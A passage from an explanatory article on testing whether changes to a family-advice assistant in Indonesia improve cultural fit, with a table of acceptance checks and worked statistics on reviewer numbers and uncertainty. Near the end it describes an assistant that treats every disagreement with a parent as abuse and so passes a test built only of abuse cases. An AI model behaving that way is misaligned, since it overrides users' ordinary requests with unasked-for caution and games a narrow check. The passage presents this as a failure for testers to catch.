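The cultural score can also mislead, because Choi and colleagues calculate it only from relevant replies. A model that gives relevant replies to 40 of 100 requests and accounts for the taboo in 20 of them scores 50%, the same as one that gives 100 relevant replies and accounts for the taboo in 50. Anyone considering a regional model, such as Indonesia's Sahabat-AI or Latin America's Latam-GPT, should ask for the number of relevant replies along with the score. An assistant that accounts for a taboo may still give advice that doesn't reflect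 a local outlook. For example, it could warn a Turkish user about the bread and then tell her to put her own needs before her mother's.

### An acceptance test

Suppose a company offers family advice in Indonesia and has changed its assistant by any of these methods. Before releasing the new version, the company should compare it with the old one on the same prompts, using pass marks set before seeing any results.

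| Check | What to do | Reason to reject the change |
|---|---|---|
| A different instrument | Use questions, and a judge, that played no part in the training or the search for a prompt | The gain appears only on the original survey |
| Rewording | Ask every question in many wordings and calculate the gain for each | The average gain is small compared with its uncertainty |
| Local free text | Have Indonesians write requests in their own words, and count irrelevant replies separately | The survey answers changed but the advice did not, or irrelevant replies increased |
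| Local reviewers | Have varied reviewers compare old and new answers without knowing which is which | A group of users is clearly worse off |
| Stereotyping | Vary the user's country and personal details separately | The advice follows the country and ignores the details |
| Rights conflicts | Include violence, threats and forced marriage, as well as ordinary quarrels | Any answer tells a user to accept abuse |

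For the rewording check, suppose the new version moves an average of 0.3 map units closer to Indonesia over 20 wordings, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across wordings (invented figures). The uncertainty of that average is about 0.9/√20, or 0.2. The gain is only one and a half times the uncertainty, so the company can't yet tell whether the change had any effect.

The company should calculate the gain for each group it serves, because an average can hide a loss like the one Bielik's retraining caused for Chinese people. If the assistant also has users in Malaysia or Singapore, the test should include them even though nobody meant to change the answers they get.

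Reviewers need to be as varied as the users. Choi and colleagues used two reviewers per country, all native speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and dropped any item that either reviewer rejected as invalid. That is a sensible way to collect taboos that most people recognise. But for an acceptance test, the company should keep the questions on which Indonesians disagree and report how each group voted, because those are the questions where a new default is most likely to suit some users at the expense of others.

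The company also needs more reviewers than it might expect. If 60% of 30 reviewers prefer the new answers, the true share could be anywhere from 42% to 78%, so most people might still prefer the old ones. With 200 reviewers, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. But if only 25 of the 200 are women from outside Java, the result for those women is no more reliable than the 30-person panel's, so the company has to recruit enough people in each group that matters.

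To check for stereotyping, a tester can write two requests from Indonesian users with the same quarrel. One user has never raised it with the family, and the other has already held three family meetings. If the assistant advises both to call a meeting, it is responding to the country and ignoring the person. The tester can also mention Indonesia in a request for a spreadsheet formula, where the country should make no difference. To see whether the change has replaced one uniform default with another, the tester can compare the variety in the assistant's answers with the variety in the reviewers' own answers.

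The test should include ordinary quarrels as well as cases about rights. An assistant that treats every disagreement with a parent as abuse would pass a test made up only of abuse cases, because it would never tell a victim to give in, but it would bring back much of the default that the company wanted to change. Reviewers should see both kinds of case mixed together and judge separately whether each answer is safe and whether it suits the user.

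A passing result applies only to the version tested. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the underlying model, because models can respond differently to the same prompt. A prompt naming China shifted GPT-4o's answers but left GPT-5's much closer to American ones.
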